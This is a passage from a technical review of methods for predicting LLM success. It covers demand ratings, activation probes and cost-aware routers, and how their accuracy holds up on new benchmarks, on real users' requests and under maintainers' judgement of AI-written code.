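Zhou and colleagues think the demand-based predictor lost accuracy mainly because its training questions covered too few combinations of demands. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, and each benchmark covers a small part of that space. Some benchmarks, such as the chemistry collection ChemLLMBench, barely overlap with the others. Zhou and colleagues expect that training on questions chosen to cover the space efficiently could raise accuracy on any new benchmark to the level of the random split.

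They also point to a shortage of very hard questions. The best LLMs still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so there were few questions on which a predictor could confidently predict failure. This can explain a low AUROC, but it doesn't explain a fall between tests well, because all three tests score the same 16,108 questions. The shortage could explain the fall only if the hard questions are concentrated in a few benchmarks, so that withholding one removes most of the examples at its level, which is a form of thin coverage. This is plausible for formal science, where the Olympiad problems in OmniMath are especially demanding.

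Noisy ratings and marking errors lower the best AUROC that any predictor could reach, but they have the same limitation as an explanation because they were also present in the random split.

Some of the supplement's extra experiments offer an indirect test. If coverage is the problem, a predictor with fewer inputs should lose less, because the same questions fill a smaller space more densely. Zhou and colleagues tried several smaller sets of inputs, with these average AUROCs:

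| Inputs to the random forest | Random split | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Adding the other 13 scales to the six-scale predictor raised its AUROC by 0.028 on the random split but only 0.005 on new benchmarks. This is consistent with both the coverage explanation and ordinary overfitting, in which extra inputs help the forest identify particular datasets. The six scales also have a small unfair advantage, because Zhou and colleagues picked them using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later withheld.

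Switching to a simpler predictor while keeping all 19 scales did not help. A logistic regression fell from 0.801 on the random split to 0.710 on new benchmarks, about as large a drop as the forest's, so too much flexibility in the forest is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A single rating by GPT-4o of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, ranked successes on new benchmarks about as well as the fine-tuned Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.699 against 0.692. Much of what carries over from one benchmark to another seems to be general difficulty. The detailed scales still improve on the single rating, raising the AUROC by about 0.05 and reducing the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.037.

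A more direct test of the coverage explanation would divide the questions in a withheld benchmark by whether the training data contain questions with similar ratings. If poor coverage is the cause, the predictor should do about as well on the questions that have such matches as it does in the random split. If it still does badly on them, then questions with the same ratings have different chances of success in different benchmarks (a conditional shift), and filling gaps in the training data's range of ratings would not fix that. There is a reason to expect some conditional shift, because rephrasing a question can change an LLM's answer while leaving the ratings the same, as Zhou and colleagues note.

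More questions of the same sort would probably not help in either case. When Zhou and colleagues removed nearly 10,000 questions from the collection, mostly at random from those with ratings very similar to other questions', the 15 LLMs' ability profiles hardly changed. The collection has many questions in some areas and very few in others. For instance, only about 300 were usable for measuring how well an LLM models other minds.

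### A withheld benchmark is still a benchmark

The hardest of the three tests is less strict than it sounds, because the withheld benchmark may resemble ones the predictor trained on. The 20 benchmarks come from nine sources, and 14 of them share a source with at least one other. Six come from TimeBench, a collection of questions about dates and the order of events. When TimeQA is withheld, the predictor may still have trained on TempReason and MenatQA, which test the same kind of reasoning. Withholding all of TimeBench would be a stricter test.

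The benchmarks also resemble one another because Zhou and colleagues chose them by the same rules. Every question needed an objective answer that a program could check, and they excluded tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers. They then removed questions that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and questions on which two LLM graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. These removals, along with some formatting failures, cut the collection by 27%, from 21,996 to 16,108 questions.

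This cleaning makes sense for measuring abilities, but people at work ask ambiguous questions and request long documents, and an operator cannot remove them before measuring the predictor's performance. The AUROC of 0.747 is therefore better read as a result for new exam-like questions than as an estimate for deployment.

### Ratings from a language model

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 LLMs whose success the ratings were used to predict. If it gives high ratings to questions it has trouble with, the ratings may partly describe GPT-4o instead of the questions. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that using LLMs to rate questions that test LLMs may be circular. They think separating the roles reduces this problem, because the rater only applies rubrics that contain human judgement.

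The method doesn't depend on one particular rater, but it does need a capable one. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the average AUROCs were 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739, almost the same as before. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was still the most predictable LLM on the random split, so its lead there did not come from rating its own test. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was a worse rater, with average AUROCs of 0.803, 0.764 and 0.714.

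Small checks against human ratings were also favourable. Five members of the research team rated 50 questions per scale and settled their larger differences by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good. It still made some odd errors. For example, it rated the demand for applied science at 4 for a multiple-choice question on the results of fertilisation, compared with the human raters' 0. When the team shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, which should not affect the ratings, agreement with the original ratings was 0.92.

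Rating also takes more computation than the reported training times suggest. The forest trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama, but the four seconds exclude the ratings. Every new request needs 18 ratings, each with up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. In the experiments, the non-reasoning LLMs had a limit of 2,000 tokens for an entire answer. For ordinary requests, running the subject model could take less computation than predicting whether it will succeed. The six-scale version would cut the rating computation by more than two thirds and lose almost no ranking accuracy on new benchmarks.

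### From exam questions to work

Since the preprint, researchers have used the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) feeds the ratings to success predictors as part of work on measuring what AI systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

The *Nature* supplement applies the rubrics to newer benchmarks, including OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad-style problems with an easy and a hard half. One of the DeepSeek models got 61.8% of the easy half right and 13.3% of the hard half. A plausible reason is that reasoning demands were mostly rated around 3 in the easy half and 4 in the hard half, and the model's ability lies in that range. But this explains results that were already known, which is easier than predicting them.

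Extending these predictors to agents is a larger step. Zhou and colleagues say their collection has few tasks that require interaction or adapting decisions to new information. The rubrics rate a question as written, but the difficulty of an agent's task may depend on what the agent finds while doing it.

Prunty and colleagues come closest to real work. They profiled six AI systems on a new set of 18 capabilities and surveyed 410 employees in six occupational areas. They found that rating individual work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions was rarely feasible, because employees cannot rate every task they do and most jobs have no dataset of tasks that an LLM could rate instead.

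Prunty and colleagues asked employees how important each capability was for their work, and used the answers to weight each system's profile. The resulting score compares how well systems suit a type of work. It does not estimate whether a system will succeed at a particular task, or even whether its abilities reach the level the work requires. The researchers recommend using the score to decide which systems to pilot, much as an employer might shortlist candidates with an aptitude test and still put the person hired on probation.

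## Activation-based predictors and routers on unseen kinds of task

Unlike a request's text and demand ratings, which describe the task, activations describe the state of the model that is about to attempt it. A predictor that uses activations might therefore depend less on topic and stay more accurate on unfamiliar work.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. After training on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the larger models gave very well calibrated estimates on held-out trivia questions. On other datasets their calibration was often poor, mostly because their estimates were too low. Larger models ranked unfamiliar questions better than smaller ones did, but training directly on a dataset still improved results on it.

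### How a probe works

More recent studies mostly leave the model as it is and fit a small separate classifier, called a probe, to its activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible:

1. Feed a question to the LLM and stop before it writes anything. By then, each layer of the network has computed a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. Save one layer's list for the last token, which can reflect the whole question.
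2. Let the LLM answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Average the saved lists over the questions the LLM got right, which gives $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over those it got wrong, which gives $\mu_{\text{false}}$.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations $h$ lie along the line from the second average to the first:

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

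Suppose each question had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for successes and (0, −2) for failures. Then $w$ is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint $\mu$ is (2, −0.5). A new question at (3, 2) scores (1 × 4 + 2.5 × 3) / 5 = 2.3, which puts it on the success side.

The probe's score is only a ranking, so an operator who wants probabilities has to fit a conversion using graded answers. The probe did as well when trained on 2,560 trivia questions as on 48,540. It needs only the question, although researchers also read activations partway through an agent's task.

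### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted the probe to TriviaQA for six open LLMs, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on five other sets of questions without refitting. They compared it with a predictor that reads OpenAI's embedding of the question, much like those in *PredictaBoard*, and with the confidence that each LLM stated when asked. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six LLMs:

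| Test questions | Probe | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The embedding predictor was slightly better than the probe on familiar questions but worse on four of the five new sets, which fits the idea that it had learned topics. However, for the largest LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence predicted success on simple arithmetic better (0.91) than the probe did (0.84).

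No method could predict success on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems take several steps. Signals in the model's initial state that relate to recalling a fact may have little to do with whether it will make a mistake partway through a calculation. This explanation is more likely than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that LLMs represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, since the probe did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?".

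Probes fitted to GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations still contained some information about success, but these probes used a different direction. Moving a trivia probe to word problems therefore produces a conditional shift. The directions fitted to the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, except for those from the city and birth-year questions. The trivia direction carried over better than the others, probably because trivia covers many topics.

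Part of the probe's success may also be less useful than it looks. Some LLMs answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as failures, and these questions had the lowest scores. A user would notice those failures without a predictor. For one LLM, the wrong birth years with the highest scores were often off by only one or a few years, and a user would probably miss these errors.

### Longer reasoning weakens the signal

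Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted probes to mathematics and coding questions, so the probes did not have to transfer from trivia. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering. Its accuracy in mathematics, scored on the most common of five answers, rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

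A small neural network did better than the linear probe at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the signal was still there but harder for a linear probe to extract. But the network did slightly worse at medium effort and much worse at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts, so it isn't a dependable fix.

One likely cause is that the activations reflect a problem's difficulty for people more accurately than its difficulty for the model. On problems from a school mathematics competition, a probe's estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true values at high effort. For estimates of the model's success rate, the correlation was 0.40, down from 0.58 at low effort. As a model learns to solve problems that people find hard, human difficulty predicts its failures less well. This also matters for demand-based predictors, because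 much of what they transferred between benchmarks seemed to be general difficulty, and for newer models, which often reason at length.

On coding questions, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. The 0.91 was for a small model that solved only 14% of the problems, and a predictor using word frequencies reached 0.86 for the same model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted to mathematics works on code.

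### From predictions to a choice of model

A router needs predictions for several models at once. In the version used by Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, the router estimates model $m$'s chance of success $\hat r(x,m)$ on request $x$ and its cost in dollars $\hat c(x,m)$, and picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,m)-\lambda\,\hat c(x,m).$$

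The cost penalty $\lambda$ determines how much a correct answer is worth in money. At $\lambda=50$ a correct answer is worth two cents, and at $\lambda=0$ the router ignores cost. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of success and costs $0.001, while a strong one has an 85% chance and costs $0.005. At $\lambda=20$ they score 0.68 and 0.75, so the router picks the strong model. At $\lambda=50$ they score 0.65 and 0.60, so it picks the cheap one.

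Adding the same amount to every model's estimated chance of success never changes which model a router picks, so predicting that a request is hard for all of them doesn't help. A router needs predictions of which models will succeed where others fail, or of when a cheaper model will do. A success predictor that only separates easy requests from hard ones can have a high AUROC for every model and still be useless for routing.

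On familiar kinds of question, probes can save a lot of money. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router matched the 92% accuracy of their best model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at about 70% lower cost. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best model's 93.3% at about two thirds of the cost, although that test had only 30 problems. On GSM8K, a cheap model specialised in mathematics was as accurate as the most expensive one (94.5% against 94.4%), so an operator could have saved money without a router by using the cheap model for every question.

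### Withholding a whole family of questions

Torti and colleagues tested routers on two collections of recorded results. RouterBench has 34,771 questions from seven benchmarks, with answers from 11 models. SPROUT has 43,887 questions from six benchmarks, with answers from 13 models. Torti and colleagues call each benchmark a family. The models are old, and the best known are GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

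Torti and colleagues' basic router is a nearest-neighbour method. It turns a new question into an embedding, finds the 100 most similar training questions, and averages each model's success and cost on them. They tested it once with other questions from the same family in the training data and once with the whole family withheld. The table gives success minus weighted cost, averaged over 13 cost penalties from 0 to 500.

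| Method | RouterBench: familiar | RouterBench: family withheld | SPROUT: familiar | SPROUT: family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one model | 0.6994 | 0.6618 | 0.7868 | 0.7575 |
| Neighbours by text embedding | 0.7282 | 0.6615 | 0.8187 | 0.7529 |
| Neighbours by hidden state | 0.7352 | 0.7007 | 0.8206 | 0.7731 |
| Family averages, text embedding | 0.7211 | 0.7006 | 0.8093 | 0.7603 |
| Family averages, hidden state | 0.7217 | 0.7157 | 0.8096 | 0.7767 |

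"Always one model" means using the model that did best on the training questions at each cost penalty, a choice that also worked less well when the questions changed. With text embeddings, the neighbour method clearly beat this baseline on familiar families. On withheld families the advantage disappeared, and on SPROUT the neighbour method did slightly worse than the baseline.

These scores, like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, come from replaying stored answers. In live traffic, an operator normally sees only the chosen model's answer, so could not calculate how the other models would have scored.

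### Why the nearest questions mislead

On familiar families, the neighbour method works mostly by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. About 95% of a new question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family on RouterBench, and about 97% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues also tried a rule that looks up the question's family and uses the model that did best on that family. This rule captured roughly three quarters of the neighbour method's gain over a single model.

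When a task family is withheld from training, the method takes most of its neighbours from a single other family, which supplied an average of 78% of them on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. For each withheld family and cost penalty, Torti and colleagues worked out which training family best predicted the differences between models. That family also supplied the most neighbours in 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench, where picking a family at random would have given about 15, and in 21 of 78 on SPROUT, where it would have given about 16. The cases are far from independent because the same families recur at every penalty, but there is little sign that choosing neighbours by text similarity leads to useful evidence.

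Similar text can mislead a router, as *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) illustrates with two Python requests. One asks for a piece of syntax and the other for the cause of a timing error across several interacting functions. An embedding would probably place them close together, although a small model could handle the first and might well fail at the second. The paper's router uses sixteen judgements about what a request requires, an approach close to demand ratings. On familiar datasets it reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the best single model.

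The misleading neighbours also made the success predictions less accurate. Torti and colleagues measured the mean squared error of predicted success, which is essentially a Brier score. On withheld families, the text-based neighbours had a higher error (0.206 on RouterBench and 0.207 on SPROUT) than a baseline that ignored the question and predicted each model's average (0.190 and 0.192).

A coarser method did better with the same embeddings. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how strongly a new question resembles each training family, then weighted each model's average result on each family by these estimates. On families withheld from training, this raised the RouterBench score by 0.039, to 0.7006, and the SPROUT score by 0.007, to 0.7603. The classifier can spread weight over several families, so one misleading family does less harm.

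### What hidden states add

The larger improvement on SPROUT came from replacing the text embedding with a hidden state, the activations from one layer of an LLM. Torti and colleagues used layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that only reads the question and is not one of the candidates. The operator therefore needs no activations from closed models, which avoids the usual access problem with probes. The hidden state is a different way of describing the request, rather than a probe of the answering model's own state.

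The neighbour method scored 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT when it used hidden states. Torti and colleagues chose layer 21 partly from earlier RouterBench results, but every layer they tried from 15 to 28 beat the text embedding.

Much of the gain on RouterBench seems to come from matching the answer format. The share of neighbours with the same format as the new question, multiple-choice or free-form, rose from 76% to almost 100%. When Torti and colleagues kept the text embedding but allowed only neighbours with the same format, they recovered about 92% of the gain on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT.

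Format probably matters because it affects cost. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a worked solution runs to many lines, so neighbours with the wrong format lead to poor cost estimates. On RouterBench, using hidden states for the cost estimates alone raised the score to 0.6965, most of the way to 0.7007, while using them for the success estimates alone gave 0.6754. The RouterBench result is therefore mainly evidence that hidden states help predict cost. On SPROUT the success estimates mattered more, scoring 0.7709 alone, compared with 0.7560 for the cost estimates alone.

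The hidden states also improved the success predictions, reducing the squared error by 14% on RouterBench and 22% on SPROUT. But when Torti and colleagues subtracted each question's average over all the models, leaving only the differences between models, the reductions shrank to 6% and 2%. Most of the improvement came from better estimates of how hard each question was for the models overall, which are useful for deciding whether to accept an answer but not for choosing which model should answer.

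Most of the gain on each benchmark also came from a single task family. GSM8K accounted for almost 90% of the improvement on RouterBench. The text embedding had matched GSM8K problems mainly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while the hidden states matched them with programming tasks and open-ended conversations. On SPROUT, about 90% of the improvement came from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions for AI assistants. Hidden states made no real difference on MMLU-Pro and lowered the score on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, from 0.550 to 0.515. With only thirteen families in total, an operator can't be confident that the next new kind of task will resemble GSM8K rather than MuSR.

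### When only accuracy matters

With $\lambda=0$, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on withheld families. On RouterBench, several matched that model's score of 0.792, presumably by always choosing it. On SPROUT, the best single model scored 0.845, the best router 0.833, and the neighbour method with hidden states 0.824. The improvements in the table come from finding requests that a cheaper model can handle. Someone who cares only about correct answers on a new kind of task would have done at least as well by sending every request to the best single model.

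A router with perfect knowledge of the recorded results would have done better, scoring 0.919 on RouterBench and 0.977 on SPROUT. But each model answered each question only once, and with 11 or 13 models, some will be right by luck. No router could predict those successes, so the best achievable score is lower by an unknown amount.

### A near shift and a far one

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) also read activations from a separate open model, but fed them into a neural network that predicts the success of all the candidate models together. One of their candidate pools has nine fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tested on MMLU-Pro, a coding benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions. On familiar questions the predictions had a mean AUROC of 0.88, but the router was only 1.2 points more accurate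 than the best single model.

They then tested two shifts, ignoring cost. For the near shift, they trained the router on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on the humanities and social sciences. The model it chose answered correctly 88.15% of the time, compared with 88.90% for a router trained on the full mixture, a difference of 0.74 points before rounding. For the far shift, they removed HLE from the training data and tested the router on it. Accuracy fell 11.43 points, from 44.33% to 32.90%.

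The near shift changed the subject but kept the exam format, the marking and roughly the same difficulty. HLE changed most of these at once. It is much harder than the exam questions, so a router trained without it has seen few questions that strong models get wrong. Changing the subject alone therefore seems to do little damage, which is consistent with the probe's good transfer from trivia to cities and birth years.

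However, the fifteenfold difference in losses exaggerates how much worse the predictions became. Almost any choice of model works on the humanities questions, where all six routers reached 82% to 88% accuracy after training on science alone. A router could therefore lose much of its ability to predict success on those questions without losing much accuracy. The choice matters a great deal on HLE, where the same six types of router ranged from 13% to 33%. Varshney and colleagues report an AUROC only for HLE, so the quality of the predictions on the two tests can't be compared directly.

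The activation-based router's AUROC on HLE was 0.64, which is weak but better than the text-based routers, none of which exceeded 0.56. Better ranking did not guarantee better choices, since GraphRouter, which links questions and models in a network built from text embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.55 on HLE but the same accuracy, 32.90%. On the near shift, two of the text-based routers lost less accuracy than the activation-based one (0.40 and 0.43 points), though they started from lower accuracy.

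Both losses may be slightly inflated, because the routers trained on the full mixture may have already seen some of the test questions. The two tests used 3,503 and 1,225 questions, while the usual 15% test share of this collection would contain only about 2,170, so there was overlap unless Varshney and colleagues made a new split. They also give no result for always using the strongest model on HLE, a simple alternative that no router beat on accuracy in Torti and colleagues' tests.

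## Real users' requests and real users' standards of success

All the tests so far moved a predictor from one set of benchmark questions to another, and a program could mark the answers. People who use an AI system write their own requests and decide whether the result is good enough. Researchers have measured how these requests and standards differ from those in benchmarks, but have rarely included a success predictor in the experiment.

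### How much requests change

WildChat is a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) groups its 479,000 English conversations by date, type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and place. Pairing the groups gave 192 shifts: 64 over time, 56 between types of user and 72 between places.

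For each shift, the researchers compared two fine-tuned copies of the same small LLM. One copy had learned from the old group's requests and the answers OpenAI's models gave. The other, which they call the oracle, had learned from the new group's data, excluding the test requests. Both copies answered 100 test requests from the new group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. With three base models and 27 training sets, this took 81 models, not counting the oracles separately, and 57,600 comparisons. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts the same prompts many times.

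The reported 73% average performance loss means that the first copy lost an average of 73% of these comparisons. The results differ greatly by type of shift. The last column gives MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are. MAUVE was 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

| Shift | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
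| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The study did not measure accuracy, so the 73% is not a fall in accuracy. If 16% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models would each lose 42%, so the copies with out-of-date training were only slightly worse than the oracles. A model could also lose every comparison and still give acceptable answers, if the oracle's answers were slightly better each time.

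The other two rows are hard to explain. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. This is probably partly because both copies in the time tests learned from the earlier months, while in the other tests their training data came from separate groups. Even so, a win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for two copies of one model that differ only in 5,000 or 10,000 training examples. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, so better data in one group can't explain the gap. It would be worth repeating these comparisons with human judges before relying on them.

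The study is only indirect evidence about success predictors, because a predictor forecasts the results of one fixed model, whereas the researchers changed the model's training and had no record of which answers were right. The study does show that a predictor's inputs would change. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later requests were longer and had more instructions about format, and heavy users often sent the same template with new contents. A predictor built on WildChat's early months would have been fitted to few requests like these.

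That covariate shift doesn't necessarily make the predicted probabilities wrong, and the study can't show whether there was also a conditional shift because it has no marked answers. Language may also explain some of the difference between places, since one of the requests the researchers chose as representative of Paris is in French, despite the restriction to English.

### Predictors trained on users' votes

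Few studies directly test predictors on real users, and the clearest tests involve predictors of which answer people will prefer, not whether an answer is correct. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a predictor trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own request. The predictor uses the text of a request to rank models for it. The researchers used it as a router on the live site from 19 to 27 January 2025. It came first, 25 points above the best single model, which on the site's Elo-type scale means winning about 54% of the decided comparisons between them.

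So a predictor can work on live requests, at least for a week and with the same kind of visitors whose votes it learned from. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a predictor fitted to a benchmark would work for users.

*RouteJudge* (2026) comes closer, because it lets users vote on routers built by many different methods. Its early results suggest that strong offline designs don't always do well with users, and some simpler methods performed about as well as more elaborate ones. But by 8 June 2026 the platform had only 109 votes. Even if all 109 had compared the same two routers, the margin of error on an even split would have been about nine percentage points either way, and the votes were spread across many more routers. Varshney and colleagues also limit their claims about their activation-based router, which they intend for subjects related to its training data and don't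 guarantee for very different requests.

### The same question, asked by a person

People may word a question differently from the benchmark it comes from. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants had to chat with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B before answering, but could otherwise use the model as they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

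The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved. The share of correct answers directly measures what a predictor fitted to the benchmark tries to estimate. They could then check how well that share predicted whether a person using the model would end up with the right answer.

The models' benchmark accuracy was a poor forecast of users' accuracy. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmark tests, their average accuracy on a subject differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points. Letting the models write freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and users' accuracy was only 0.45 or 0.46, depending on whether people first tried the question alone. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users'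 results had followed the model's own success rates, so the small number of users per question explains little of the gap. Even a perfect estimate of the benchmark success rate would have correlated no better with users' accuracy.

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the person copies the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In 69% of these conversations, the user had not closely reproduced the question, often leaving out information needed to solve it. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the failures did not come from users rejecting a correct answer.

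A predictor that takes the user's actual message as input might detect that the message is missing information. But benchmark questions are complete, so a predictor fitted to them has no incomplete requests to learn from.

People also corrected the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. As a result, GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama in free-text accuracy shrank to 9 points when people asked the model right away, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. An operator who used results from the models alone to decide whether GPT-4o was worth its price would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

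Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate the participants, using conversations about 237 of the questions. On the other 159, conversations between this simulated user and each model predicted real users' accuracy with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The correlations using the models' free-text accuracy alone were 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulator improved prediction clearly for GPT-4o and slightly for Llama. Both models are old, and paid participants answering exam questions may behave differently from people with their own questions.

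### When people choose what to delegate

Users are success predictors too. They form beliefs about what a model can do and tend to give it the tasks they expect it to do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the performance of model $f$ in use as

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x)).$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the model's work that consists of question $x$. These shares are the same for every model on a benchmark, but in real use they depend on what people believe about each model.

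A more capable model can fail more often in use if users overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the user may give it equal numbers of problems from all three subjects, and it then gets a third of them wrong.

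Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 benchmark tasks. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.81. They then used it to predict what people would believe about eight LLMs, and compared these predicted beliefs with the models' actual results.

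When successes and failures counted equally, people's estimated beliefs matched GPT-4's performance best, with a score of 0.569. When failures counted 99 times as much as successes, as they would for a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a very weak model, scored highest, at 0.392.

The reversal rests on a small difference. Because failures are weighted so heavily, the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that people assigned to questions the model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering these questions correctly, so they were too optimistic about both by nearly the same amount. The calculation also averages beliefs over all questions, although a user who insisted on 99% certainty would presumably delegate few of them.

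Even users who can tell which requests are hard would affect a predictor's measured performance. In the running example, suppose users recognise the 200 hard requests and do them by hand. The predictor then gives every request it receives a 0.95 chance of success, and 95% succeed. It is still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.5 because users have already separated the hard requests from the easy ones, which was the only distinction it could make.

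### Passing tests and being accepted

The standard of success matters as much as the requests. Programming offers the best evidence of this because researchers can compare automatic tests with the judgement of the people who would use the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and the attempt succeeds if it passes tests the model has not seen. In a real project, the maintainers would receive the change as a pull request and decide whether to merge it.

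For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The share of attempts they would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

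Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68%. After METR scaled the merge rates so that the human changes scored 100%, the gap was still 24.2 points. The scaled figure is fairer for comparing AI with human work, but the unscaled figure is the one to use for predicting maintainers' decisions. If reviewers approve only 68% of changes that were once merged, a predictor would rarely be justified in giving a new change a 90% chance of approval.

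Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the maintainers found that the change had not solved the problem or had broken other code, even though the tests passed. The models had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would have, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. METR favoured the models in one respect, by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. It had previously compared tests with its own staff's code review, on only 18 tasks and with one model. Those tasks were much larger, though, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17 in the newer study.

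### A calibrated predictor that becomes overconfident

Suppose a predictor fitted to test results gives 500 routine tasks a 90% chance of passing and 500 hard tasks a 50% chance, and both predictions match the test results exactly. Suppose also that maintainers merge half of the routine changes that pass, 40% of the hard changes that pass, and none that fail. These merge rates are invented, but they are in line with METR's finding that unscaled merge rates were between a third and a half of test pass rates.

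| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 90% | 50% |
| Pass the tests | 450 (90%) | 250 (50%) |
| Merged by maintainers | 225 (45%) | 100 (20%) |

The predictor's ECE is 0 when success is judged by the tests but 0.375 when it is judged by merges, because its estimates are then 45 points too high on routine tasks and 30 points too high on hard ones. An operator who accepts every task with a predicted chance of success of at least 90% expects one failure in ten. Coverage is 50% under either standard, but 55% of the accepted changes fail the merge standard. AUROC worsens less than calibration, falling from 0.74 to 0.64, because routine tasks still succeed more often than hard ones.

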